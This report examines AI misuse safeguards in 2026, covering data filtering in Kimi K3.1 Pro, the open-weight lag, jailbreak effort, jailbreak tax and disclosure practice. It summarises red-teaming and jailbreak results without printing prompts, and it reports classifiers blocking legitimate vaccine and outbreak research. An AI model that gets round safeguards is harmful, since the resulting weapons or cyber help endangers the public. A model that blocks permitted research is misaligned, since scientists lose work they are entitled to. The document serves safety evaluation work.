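### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

When the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had taken a similar approach to hacking by removing cyberattack material from the model's training. The parameters were due to be released by 4 November. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

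*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks practised during reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks. To measure the effect, it compared the released model with a version trained with the security material and tasks left in. Each had three attempts to turn recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, into working exploits.

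| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The version that kept the hacking material gained 57 percentage points over K3. Removing that material took away less than 10 of those points, so about five-sixths of the improvement in hacking remained, probably because exploiting a flaw draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. A developer can take out virus sequences and leave a model that still understands other proteins, but it is much harder to remove hacking from a model that has to be good at finding and fixing bugs.

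Even the 9.5-point drop is uncertain. The four scores match a 21-task test on which the models solved 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks, though a multiple of 21 tasks would also fit. If there were only 21, the model solved two fewer tasks with the cuts, a difference that could easily be luck. The improvement over K3 would still be far too large to be luck.

This also shouldn't be treated as a full test of filtering, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with a great deal of extra training. The cuts presumably left untouched what K3 had already learned, and filtering from the start might have had a larger effect. But Moonshot doesn't appear to have published a test of how cheaply someone could train the missing skills back in. K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters, about a thousand times as many as the largest protein model in AISI's study, so retraining it would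 cost far more than $80.

The cuts achieved Moonshot's stated aim in a narrow sense. Without them, K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's open-weight model on this test, and with them it came slightly behind. But an attacker can use DeepSeek's model instead. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, for instance by checking old programs that rarely get a security review. Maier takes this argument seriously but points out that outsiders can't check the internal benchmark behind Moonshot's comparison with closed models.

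### How much time safeguards buy

AISI argues that safeguards give defenders an "adaptation buffer", or time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and easy to get. This argument takes open-weight models into account, but the buffer lasts at most until an open-weight model catches up with the closed ones.

Researchers usually measure this lag as the number of months between an open model's release and that of the earliest closed model that did as well. In July 2026, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on 70 short hacking tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives further estimates on its page *Open-weight models*.

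| Published | Estimate by | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 months |
| December 2025 | AISI | General ability and long tasks | 4 to 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking for most of 2025, so the buffer may have become shorter, though Epoch AI's October figure makes this less clear. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts it at 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Public tests probably make open models look more capable than they are, because developers may train them with those tests in mind.

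A lag of only a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, as yaroslavvb (2026) notes in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. On hacking, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about Kimi K3 in July.

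The abilities that worry AISI most arrived in April 2026 with two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warns that its July estimate doesn't predict when open models will gain the same abilities. A lag of six or seven months would put that in October or November, and there are signs that open models are getting close. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because a fix shows where the flaw is.

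The safeguards themselves may lengthen the lag. A US official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder suggests this could explain why K3 was much weaker at hacking than in other areas, since Anthropic's classifiers would have blocked most useful hacking answers. The accusation is unproven, and any such effect was short-lived, because about three months later K3.1 Pro raised the score on Moonshot's exploit test from 33% to 81%.

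For skilled attackers, the buffer is much shorter than any of these estimates. AISI's experts needed six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5, so a comparable group wouldn't have to wait six months for an open model. The safeguards mainly delay people who can't find a jailbreak or get one from someone else. After an open release, cost won't stop those people for long. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

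Whether a lag of a few months is enough depends on how defenders use it. Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, argues that they strengthen defence because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Half a year is long enough to find and fix many flaws in major software, but many organisations will take longer to install the fixes. Preparing for new biological threats can take years, and the hacking estimates don't show how long open models will lag in biology.

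## How far the effort needed has risen

Safeguards on a closed model delay a skilled attacker for about as long as it takes to find a jailbreak. For biological misuse, finding one has almost certainly come to take longer at the best-defended companies since 2024. There are too few comparable results to show a trend for cyber misuse. Whether jailbreaks for other misuse now take longer to find depends heavily on the company.

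The table lists the main results by date. AISI published the figures for the unnamed systems, The Decoder reported AISI's result for GPT-5.5, and Timm and colleagues describe FAR.AI's comparison of four flagship models. The DeepSeek-V4-Pro figure comes from a separate FAR.AI test, and the rest come from the developers.

| Date | System | Risk category | Tester | Access | Bar for success | Effort | Universal jailbreak? |
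| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024–25 | Unnamed, earlier | Biological | AISI | Not stated | Range of requests, accurate answers | 10 minutes | Yes |
| 2024–25 | Unnamed, six months later | Biological | AISI | Not stated | Same | Over 7 hours | Yes |
| Published early 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prototype classifiers | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Invited bounty | Outline of the safeguards | All ten questions | About 4,720 hours | No |
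| February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cheaper classifiers | Chemical | Public | Instant grading | All eight questions | About 3,700 hours | Yes, one |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biological | AISI | Grey-box | No number stated | Not published | Yes, seven |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Biological | AISI | Grey-box | No number stated | Not published | One jailbreak passed every layer |
| By December 2025 | Unnamed | Non-biological | AISI | Not stated | Range of requests, accurate answers | 10 minutes | Yes |
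| Published 2026 | Claude, original classifiers | Chemical and biological | Bounty | Not stated | All eight questions, half detail | 27 hours per success | Yes, four |
| Published 2026 | Claude, final classifiers | Chemical and biological | Bounty | Not stated | Same | 1,736 hours | No |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyber | AISI | Not stated | Every query OpenAI supplied | 6 hours | Yes |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Weapons and cyber | FAR.AI | Developer's API | Share of requests answered | 15 minutes | Yes |
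| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Cyber | AISI | Not stated | Reliable on long tasks | Hours, then two days | Not yet |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Cyber | AISI | Grey-box | No number stated | Often within hours | Yes, every round |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Five categories | FAR.AI | Public API | 75% of 72 requests | 1,500 fixed attacks each | No |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Five categories | FAR.AI | Public API | Same | $58 and $278 on average | Yes, except in biology |
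| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Biological and cyber | Four private firms | Some grey-box | Broad, with ability preserved | Not published | No |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Cyber | Trajectory Labs | Not stated | No number stated | 74 hours | No |

### Biological misuse

AISI's first two results are the only ones for biology that measure the same thing in hours at two dates. The hours rose greatly between them, but two results can't show whether the rise was steady or happened in a single jump. OpenAI's 2025 system cards give the number of jailbreaks AISI found but not how long AISI took to find them, and AISI doesn't appear to have published any hours for biology since its Trends Report.

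Other comparisons use different units, and most also suggest that the effort needed has risen. Anthropic's bounty participants found four universal jailbreaks for the original classifiers and none for the final version. FAR.AI's expert had ten for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5.

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 with its monitor off withstood 11.5% of a fixed set of attacks on high-risk biology, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol withstood only 5.8%. GPT-6 Astra then reached 97.3%. OpenAI had built these attacks to beat earlier models, but the scores still suggest that a newer model isn't automatically harder to jailbreak. Overall, there is good evidence that the effort needed has risen, but very weak evidence for any particular rate of increase.

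### Cyber misuse

Two AISI results show no rise in the effort needed to break cyber safeguards. AISI needed six hours for GPT-5.5 and often only hours per round for GPT-5.6, released about three months later.

Claude Fable 5 seems to have resisted jailbreaking for longer than GPT-5.5. AISI got answers to single questions within hours, but after about two more days it still had no reliable method for long tasks. Its GPT-5.5 jailbreak, by contrast, worked over many exchanges. However, the Fable 5 results were interim, and AISI warned against such comparisons.

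GPT-6 Astra gave the first real sign that OpenAI's models had become harder to jailbreak. Private red-teamers had reported weaknesses in GPT-5.6, but none of the four firms found a qualifying jailbreak for Astra. However, OpenAI had also tightened the criteria, and it does not report how many hours either test took. The improvement is plausible but will remain unmeasured until AISI or a similar organization publishes how long it takes to jailbreak Astra.

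### Other misuse

There is no later figure to compare with AISI's 10-minute figure for non-biological misuse. The effort needed to jailbreak some companies' models doesn't seem to have risen at all. Outside biology, FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 about as easy to jailbreak as Grok 4.3, or easier, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was vulnerable to a jailbreak written for the previous version.

OpenAI's models have become harder to jailbreak, but most of the gain came with GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI used new training methods against such attacks. When tested without the other safeguards, GPT-5.5 withstood 22.3% of a fixed set of attacks seeking help with moderate violence, GPT-5.6 Sol 21.6% and GPT-6 Astra 94.7%. For severe violence, the figures were 38.0%, 48.3% and 98.3%.

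The security vendor 0DIN tested known jailbreaks on three Claude models and found that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 (Hall, 2026, *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*). If an attacker tried the same collection in random order each time, the first success would take, on average, about 11 times as many tries on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.7 (131 ÷ 12). The true difference could be smaller, because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing. The jailbreaks were also not necessarily universal, and testing old methods mainly shows whether a developer has caught up with known attacks.

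### Why the hours are hard to compare

Estimates of the effort needed depend heavily on whose hours they count. In Anthropic's February 2025 demonstration, the four successful participants spent an average of about 50 hours each. All the participants together spent about 3,700 hours, 74 times as many, on the same safeguards in the same week, and only one found a clearly universal jailbreak. AISI's figure of seven hours is closer to the average for successful participants, because it covers an expert who succeeded, while most bounty totals include everyone's hours.

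Testers also get better. OpenAI uses many of the same outside organisations for launch after launch and notes that they learn its rules and build up techniques over time. Grey-box access speeds them up further. In the 2025 biological tests, OpenAI even gave AISI prototypes of unreleased safeguards. A rough formula shows the effect:

measured hours = difficulty of the safeguards ÷ (testers' skill × help from access)

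AISI's similar times for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 don't establish whether the safeguards improved. If new safeguards were four times as difficult to break, but the testers worked twice as fast and could see enough to halve the search again, the measured time would stay the same.

Time spent on automated search can't be converted into expert time. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours attacking GPT-5.6, and AISI's experts still found new jailbreaks within hours.

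Repeated tests are harder to interpret after a fix, because the fix may stop only the reported attack. If a small change to an old jailbreak gets around it, the next search starts close to a working attack, and the time it takes reflects the effort of adapting an attack rather than inventing one. Adapting isn't always quick, though. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt one of its jailbreaks to safeguards like Fable 5's.

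By the rule of three, a failed search implies that the average search time is at least about a third of the hours spent. That lower limit is about 580 hours for the 1,736 hours spent on Anthropic's final classifiers, but only about 25 hours for Trajectory Labs' 74 hours on Fable 5.1. SC Media reports that 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying and failing to create ransomware using Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards. That gives a limit of just under seven hours, hardly more than AISI needed for GPT-5.5.

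Anthropic said in June that testers had spent thousands of hours in total on Fable 5's safeguards. That figure combines the hours of government experts, private firms and Anthropic's own staff, who had different skills and goals, so it doesn't necessarily indicate a much higher limit.

Measuring the trend properly would require running the same attackers, with the same access, against each new model. OpenAI does something similar with automated attackers that adapt over several turns. It counts a model as successful at a given number of attempts only if the model withstands all of them, so the results show how protection weakens as the attacker makes more attempts.

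### Two results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI reported that AISI had found one in every round. Both results can be correct because the testers searched differently.

FAR.AI prepared its 1,500 attacks in advance and ran them through the public API. AISI's experts had grey-box access and could adapt their attacks to what they saw. Timm and colleagues say that fixed attacks tend to stall against the most robust models, where adaptive attacks can be particularly effective.

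The system had also changed between the two sets of tests. AISI's reported rounds took place before the launch on 9 July, and OpenAI then worked to stop the jailbreaks AISI had found. By the time FAR.AI tested Sol in the week of 13 July, some of those jailbreaks would probably have failed, though AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

FAR.AI's head doesn't seem to see a contradiction either. In an article calling for better reporting of jailbreaks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the universal jailbreak of Sol for cyberattacks alongside FAR.AI's own results. FAR.AI's test is the better guide for an attacker who mostly recombines known methods, while AISI's is better for a skilled team that invents new ones. Such a team would normally lack AISI's view of the safeguards, though, and need longer.

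### What happens when attackers share

Most published figures measure the effort the first person needs to find a jailbreak. Everyone else can copy it, so the search cost per user is the total cost divided by the number of users. The next table calculates this for AISI's two searches for biological misuse jailbreaks, assuming an expert's time costs $200 an hour.

| People sharing the jailbreak | Cost each, 10-minute search | Cost each, 7-hour search |
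| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $33 | $1,400 |
| 42 | $0.79 | $33 |
| 1,000 | $0.03 | $1.40 |

If 42 people split the cost of the harder jailbreak, each pays as much as a lone attacker paid for the easier one. Sharing also lets novices use a jailbreak they could never have found themselves, which matters more to them than the money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that FAR.AI's dollar figures aren't market prices. A seller with many customers could charge each of them much less than it cost to find the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, which is evidence that attackers pass on such knowledge.

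But a widely shared jailbreak is easier for the developer to discover. If each user has a 1% chance per day of exposing it, and the developer then fixes it at once, one user keeps the jailbreak for about 100 days on average and ten users keep it for about ten. In this simple model, sharing no longer lowers the cost per day of use, because attackers get roughly 100 days of use in total either way, at $14 a day for the seven-hour search.

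If the developer takes another 30 days to fix the jailbreak, one user gets about 130 days of use and ten users get about 400 between them, which cuts the cost to $3.50 a day. Fast detection and repair can therefore matter as much as making jailbreaks take longer to find, but they don't help much against someone who needs the model for only an afternoon.

### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

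A jailbreak is less valuable if it makes the model much worse at its work. Researchers call this loss of capability the jailbreak tax. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from bug-bounty participants and expert red-teamers, including some at AISI.

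The researchers, all at Anthropic, used five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mainly about biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for an answer and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

| Test | Average share of accuracy lost |
| --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5, all question sets | 33.1% |
| Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort, all question sets | 7.7% |
| All models, questions that mostly need recall | 12.0% |
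| All models, questions that need the most reasoning | 21.8% |
| Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, AISI's automated attack only | 2% |
| Opus 4.6 without refusals, preliminary test on a longer task, some of the jailbreaks | 40% |

More capable models lost less performance under almost every jailbreak, partly because weaker models often couldn't understand elaborate jailbreak prompts. Longer jailbreaks reduced performance more across all the models (rank correlation 0.69), while the simpler ones reduced it very little on every model above Haiku.

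Multiple-choice scores make the losses look smaller than they are, because a model that knows nothing still guesses some answers correctly. Zhu and colleagues' averages imply that Haiku 4.5 fell from about 62% to 41% and Opus 4.6 from about 92% to 85%. If every question had four options, guessing would score 25%, and Haiku would have lost more than half of its score above that level and Opus about 11%.

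The 40% loss on the longer task shows why a short quiz can be misleading. If a jailbreak reduced the chance of success at each step by 7.7%, the chance of completing six steps would fall by 38% (1 − 0.923^6). But averages include jailbreaks that a sensible attacker wouldn't choose. The best jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search barely affected GPT-5.6 Sol's success on long hacking tasks.

AISI's automated attack is the most worrying case because it succeeded against real safeguards with only a small loss. A single run by Anthropic's researchers produced 135 variants. When they applied these to 25 forbidden biology prompts on three protected Claude models, Anthropic's newest deployed classifier let 92–100% of the exchanges through. The share of harmful answers may be lower, because some of those exchanges may have contained refusals, which a classifier isn't meant to block. Even so, the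 result means that the long searches in Anthropic's bounties don't measure how well the classifiers withstand automated attacks.

Earlier research found that jailbreaks caused larger losses of ability. According to Zhu and colleagues, a 2025 study by Nikolić and colleagues tested eight attacks on Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku and found losses from almost nothing to more than 90%. A 2024 study by Souly and colleagues found that many published attacks got models to comply but with poor answers. These results don't conflict much with the new ones, because the older models were weaker and some attacks reduced ability only slightly even then. A strong model now keeps most of its ability under most of the jailbreaks tested.

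Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a model less dangerous. This seems right for answering questions, but the evidence for long tasks is thinner and mixed. The 40% loss comes from a preliminary test of one Claude model, while the jailbreaks that AISI found in GPT-5.6 appeared to preserve its hacking ability, as did OpenAI's own. Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, and future ones may have to be more elaborate.

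### What the public record leaves out

Much of the evidence needed to settle these questions is secret. AISI doesn't name the systems in its Trends Report. OpenAI and Anthropic both require participants in their biological bug bounties to sign confidentiality agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's agreement covers jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", unless the company consents to disclosure. It is unclear whether a participant may warn a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model.

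Developers usually decide for themselves how serious a report is, often by criteria they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to play down results, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Fear of lawsuits may give them another reason, since a record of a known weakness could later help prove negligence. When outsiders claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, Anthropic disputed the claim, SecurityWeek reported. Anthropic may well have been right, but readers had no independent judgement to consult.

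Most other companies have no proper channel for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude them from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says fixing such problems takes long-term work across several fields, and it relies on the feedback buttons in its products. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the jailbreak produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

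The developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A working jailbreak is dangerous until the company fixes it, and a description of the safeguards can help the next attacker. OpenAI leaves details out of its public system cards for that reason and shares some with selected outsiders. Critics also accept the need for some secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say confidentiality agreements address a serious risk, and FAR.AI gives the unredacted version of its own report only to governments, developers and established researchers.

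These reasons apply much more to prompts and methods than to results. An attacker would gain very little from reading that participants found three universal jailbreaks in 900 hours and that fixes took a week. Anthropic has published figures of this kind for several bounties without obvious harm. The lack of such figures elsewhere probably makes safeguards look stronger than they are, because companies have more reason to announce a failed attack than a successful one.

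Barton-Cooper and Gleave want agreements that let researchers describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place, and published grading criteria with a right of appeal. Anthropic's draft severity scale is a start, but it covers only cyber misuse. The company's newer reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open than its biological one. It doesn't pay, but anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

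For the longer term, the two authors propose an independent body that would grade reports, alert every affected company, and publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took. Software security has had such a coordinator, CERT/CC, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to CERT/CC, but companies don't have to respond.

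## Why biological misuse is usually better defended

Biological misuse is usually among the best-defended categories when a system's safeguards are uneven. AISI needed about 30 times as long to jailbreak one model for biological requests as for other requests. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in every category except biology.

Five explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true. Developers may have started working on biology earlier. Dangerous biology may be easier to separate from ordinary work than hacking is. Withholding biological information may also be simpler than tracking the long series of actions involved in cyber misuse. A classifier built for biology does not protect against misuse in other subjects. Finally, governments, customers and researchers may have pressed developers hardest for biological safeguards.

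### Biology came first

The companies' own documents show that they treated biological risk as serious before cyber risk.

| Date | Company | Risk | Step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Biology | Switches on AI Safety Level 3 for Claude Opus 4, with classifiers only for biological weapons |
| June 2025 | OpenAI | Biology | Sets out its preparations as its models approach the High level |
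| July 2025 | OpenAI | Biology | Treats ChatGPT agent as High |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Cyber | Releases the first model it treats as High |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Cyber | Can't rule out that GPT-6 Astra is Critical, the level above High |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Cyber | Rates Astra as Critical |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the June 2025 date, and OpenAI's later post about Astra gives the February 2026 date. At OpenAI, biology was therefore about seven months ahead of cyber. At Anthropic, the much stricter cyber safeguards came with Fable 5, a year after the biological ones.

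Safeguards against biological misuse came first partly because models became capable in biology sooner than in hacking. In AISI's tests, models first beat biologists with PhDs on open-ended questions in early 2024. In late 2023, they could complete fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, and none completed an expert-level one until 2025.

Developers also consider the worst outcomes of biological misuse more serious than those of other misuse. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team says a virus could spread far beyond its first target, and that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have made the materials easier to get. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that biology was "by far the area I'm most worried about", according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026).

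The timing fits AISI's results. When AISI published its 30-fold gap in December 2025, OpenAI had been treating models as High for biology for five months but had not yet released one it treated as High for cyber.

The late start may not fully explain why cyber safeguards are weaker. In August 2025, a month after OpenAI first treated a model as High for biology, AISI found one jailbreak that got past every layer of GPT-5's safeguards. By July 2026, five months after the cyber rating, AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6. This suggests that cyber safeguards were no stronger after five months than biological ones had been after one. The comparison is rough, because AISI's testers had another year of practice by then and OpenAI had begun its biological preparations before the formal rating.

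### Overlap with legitimate work

AISI suggests that misuse is easier to block when similar requests have few harmless uses, and people often assume that this makes biological misuse easier to block than cyber misuse. Security professionals attack systems every day to protect them, while hardly anyone has a good reason to make a pathogen more dangerous.

Anthropic describes biology as less clear-cut. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that two of them involved gain-of-function research, which makes a virus more dangerous in order to study it. Common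 Dreams quotes Anthropic's assessment that sophisticated users rely on this ambiguity for "plausible deniability".

Biological misuse may still be easier to defend against, because fewer harmless conversations get blocked by mistake. Suppose that in a million conversations, 1,000 harmless ones look like dangerous biology and 50,000 look like hacking. A filter that wrongly blocks 20% of each group would block 200 biology conversations and 10,000 programming conversations. To wrongly block only 200 programming conversations, the filter would need an error rate of 0.4%, and a filter set to block that rarely would let many more attackers through.

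Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 fits this version of the explanation. The company blocked almost all biology questions at launch because refining the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Doing the same for cyber would have meant blocking most programming, which is one of the main reasons people pay for such a model. So the biological safeguards may be strong partly because a developer can make them crude without blocking much of what customers pay for.

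Overlap with legitimate work doesn't explain why safeguards are stronger for some kinds of weapon than others. Timm and colleagues report that the outside specialists who checked FAR.AI's technical requests largely agreed that those on biology, nuclear and radiological weapons, and hacking were clearly meant for misuse. Yet Gemini's system blocked 99% of the plain biological requests and none of the nuclear, radiological or cyber ones. Very few people have a legitimate need for help with a nuclear weapon, so if overlap were decisive, Gemini should have blocked those requests too.

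### What the safeguards cost biologists

Wrongly blocking even a few users can matter if they are working on vaccines or an outbreak. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. The claim apparently comes from the Wall Street Journal. The Next Web doesn't say which model the researchers used, what they asked, or whether the block delayed their work. Neither the CDC nor Anthropic appears to have publicly confirmed the report.

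It is plausible, however. In *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, posted in May 2026, a user called pell described asking Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. The safety filters paused the chat and offered to continue it with an older model. One user's post doesn't show what happened at the CDC, but it suggests that the filters could stop an ordinary question about the same virus. Anthropic lets organisations apply for exemptions, and it isn't known whether the CDC had one.

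In *Same vaccine question, three AI models, different answers*, a researcher working on a Lassa fever vaccine describes asking ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for help with an established design method after the Nigerian government called for vaccine designs. The experience led the researcher to ask how safeguards against biological harm could avoid restricting work meant to prevent disease.

Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifiers in August 2026 but said the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives vetted professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. This should help established laboratories most, since a small team responding to an emergency may not have time to apply.

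None of these accounts measures how much research the safeguards have slowed. A blocked scientist may be able to switch to another model within a few minutes, or may have no other tool good enough for the job.

### Withholding answers and following actions

Someone who gets biological instructions from a model still has to do the laboratory work, whereas a model with software tools can carry out much of a cyberattack itself. Cyber safeguards therefore have to judge a series of actions, many of which look like normal security work, and this may be harder than recognising a dangerous answer. OpenAI's cyber monitor for GPT-5.6 missed a larger share of harmful exchanges than its biological one, though the two were tested on different sets.

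FAR.AI's results show that the form of the harm can't be the main reason for the gap in Grok and Gemini. FAR.AI tested every category through ordinary chat, without tools or long tasks, so the requests about cyber misuse, explosives and nuclear weapons asked for information, just as the biological ones did. Both models still did much worse in those categories than in biology.

Long tasks can also help the defender. AISI, for example, couldn't reliably extend its jailbreak of Fable 5 beyond single questions. But its jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked over many exchanges, so defenders can't depend on task length alone.

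The two subjects also differ less than they first seem to. OpenAI expects someone developing a biological weapon to need help over weeks or months. Anthropic's staff found that requests that looked beneficial individually could show clear signs of misuse when examined together. Biological safeguards that check only single answers would also miss misuse spread across several requests.

### Classifiers built for one subject

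The most direct explanation is that a biology classifier checks only for biology. In FAR.AI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol's system stopped most plain requests about biology and cyber before the model began to answer, but few of those in the other three categories. Biology and cyber are also the subjects for which OpenAI reports how well dedicated monitors perform.

Whether a developer has built and switched on a strong cyber filter seems to matter more than whether the misuse is biological or cyber. Fable 5 held up as well in FAR.AI's cyber tests as in the biological ones, which makes it the best counterexample to the idea that hacking is inherently harder to defend against. The filters of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference between the two subjects, while those of Grok and Gemini showed a very large one and blocked none of the plain cyber requests.

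This evidence is limited because a filter that stops plain requests may fail against a skilled attacker, as GPT-5.6's did against AISI. Fable 5's cyber safeguards matched its biological ones against a fixed set of known attacks, but there is no comparable result for expert attackers who adapt their methods.

Chemistry is also a partial exception. OpenAI treats biology and chemistry as one risk area, yet it relied on Sol's refusals and later checks to stop nearly all of FAR.AI's chemical requests. A category can be fairly well protected without a strong input filter, but it then has fewer defenses left if one fails.

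### Fraud and other misuse without a dedicated classifier

An Anthropic spokesperson told Business Insider that Fable 5's safety classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers (*Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity*, 2026). Fraud isn't among these categories, so protection against it depends mainly on the model's own refusals and on account review.

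Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence used automated attackers to try 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories on three Claude models (*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. The table combines the two types of attack that Franco ran on all three models. Two of the crime figures are calculated from the published counts.

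| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Criminal and economic, including fraud | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| All ten categories | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

Opus 4.8 was about equally weak on hacking and on crime. Fable 5.1 was more than ten times as likely to give a harmful answer about crime as about hacking, as one would expect if strong classifiers guard only against hacking. For white-collar crime, the success rate on Fable 5.1 reached 31.7%.

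Fable 5 complicates this explanation, because it did well in the crime category without a dedicated classifier. General refusals can evidently protect a category, but the improvement didn't last into the next version. Part of Fable 5's lead comes from its returning no answer to 44% of the attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1.

The jump between those two versions is also uncertain. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which could have raised the success rates. Cyber successes rose about fourfold from a tiny base and crime successes rose about eightfold, so a better attacker might explain a good part of the change. It doesn't easily explain the child safety result, where the rate fell slightly. The comparison between categories within Fable 5.1 avoids this problem because the same attacker produced all the results.

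Franco's categories don't include biology, the best-defended subject, so his results can't show how much weaker the safeguards against crime are. His results are also success rates for separate attacks, so they don't show whether one method would work for fraud in general. Cisco's single-prompt tests of other companies' models give some support, since those models were weakest on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice.

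Developers have understandable reasons to leave fraud for later. A single scam does far less damage than an epidemic, and a fraudulent payment reminder can look exactly like a real one. But a scammer may need to generate only one short message to send to thousands of people, which leaves little for account reviewers to notice.

### Pressure from outside

Researchers warned about biology early. The Star reports that in 2023 the biologist Kevin Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help assembling a deadly pathogen and got accurate instructions. He packed the unassembled biological pieces in a box, which a colleague took to a White House meeting. Anthropic and OpenAI switched on their strongest biological safeguards two years later. The warning could have influenced their decision, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

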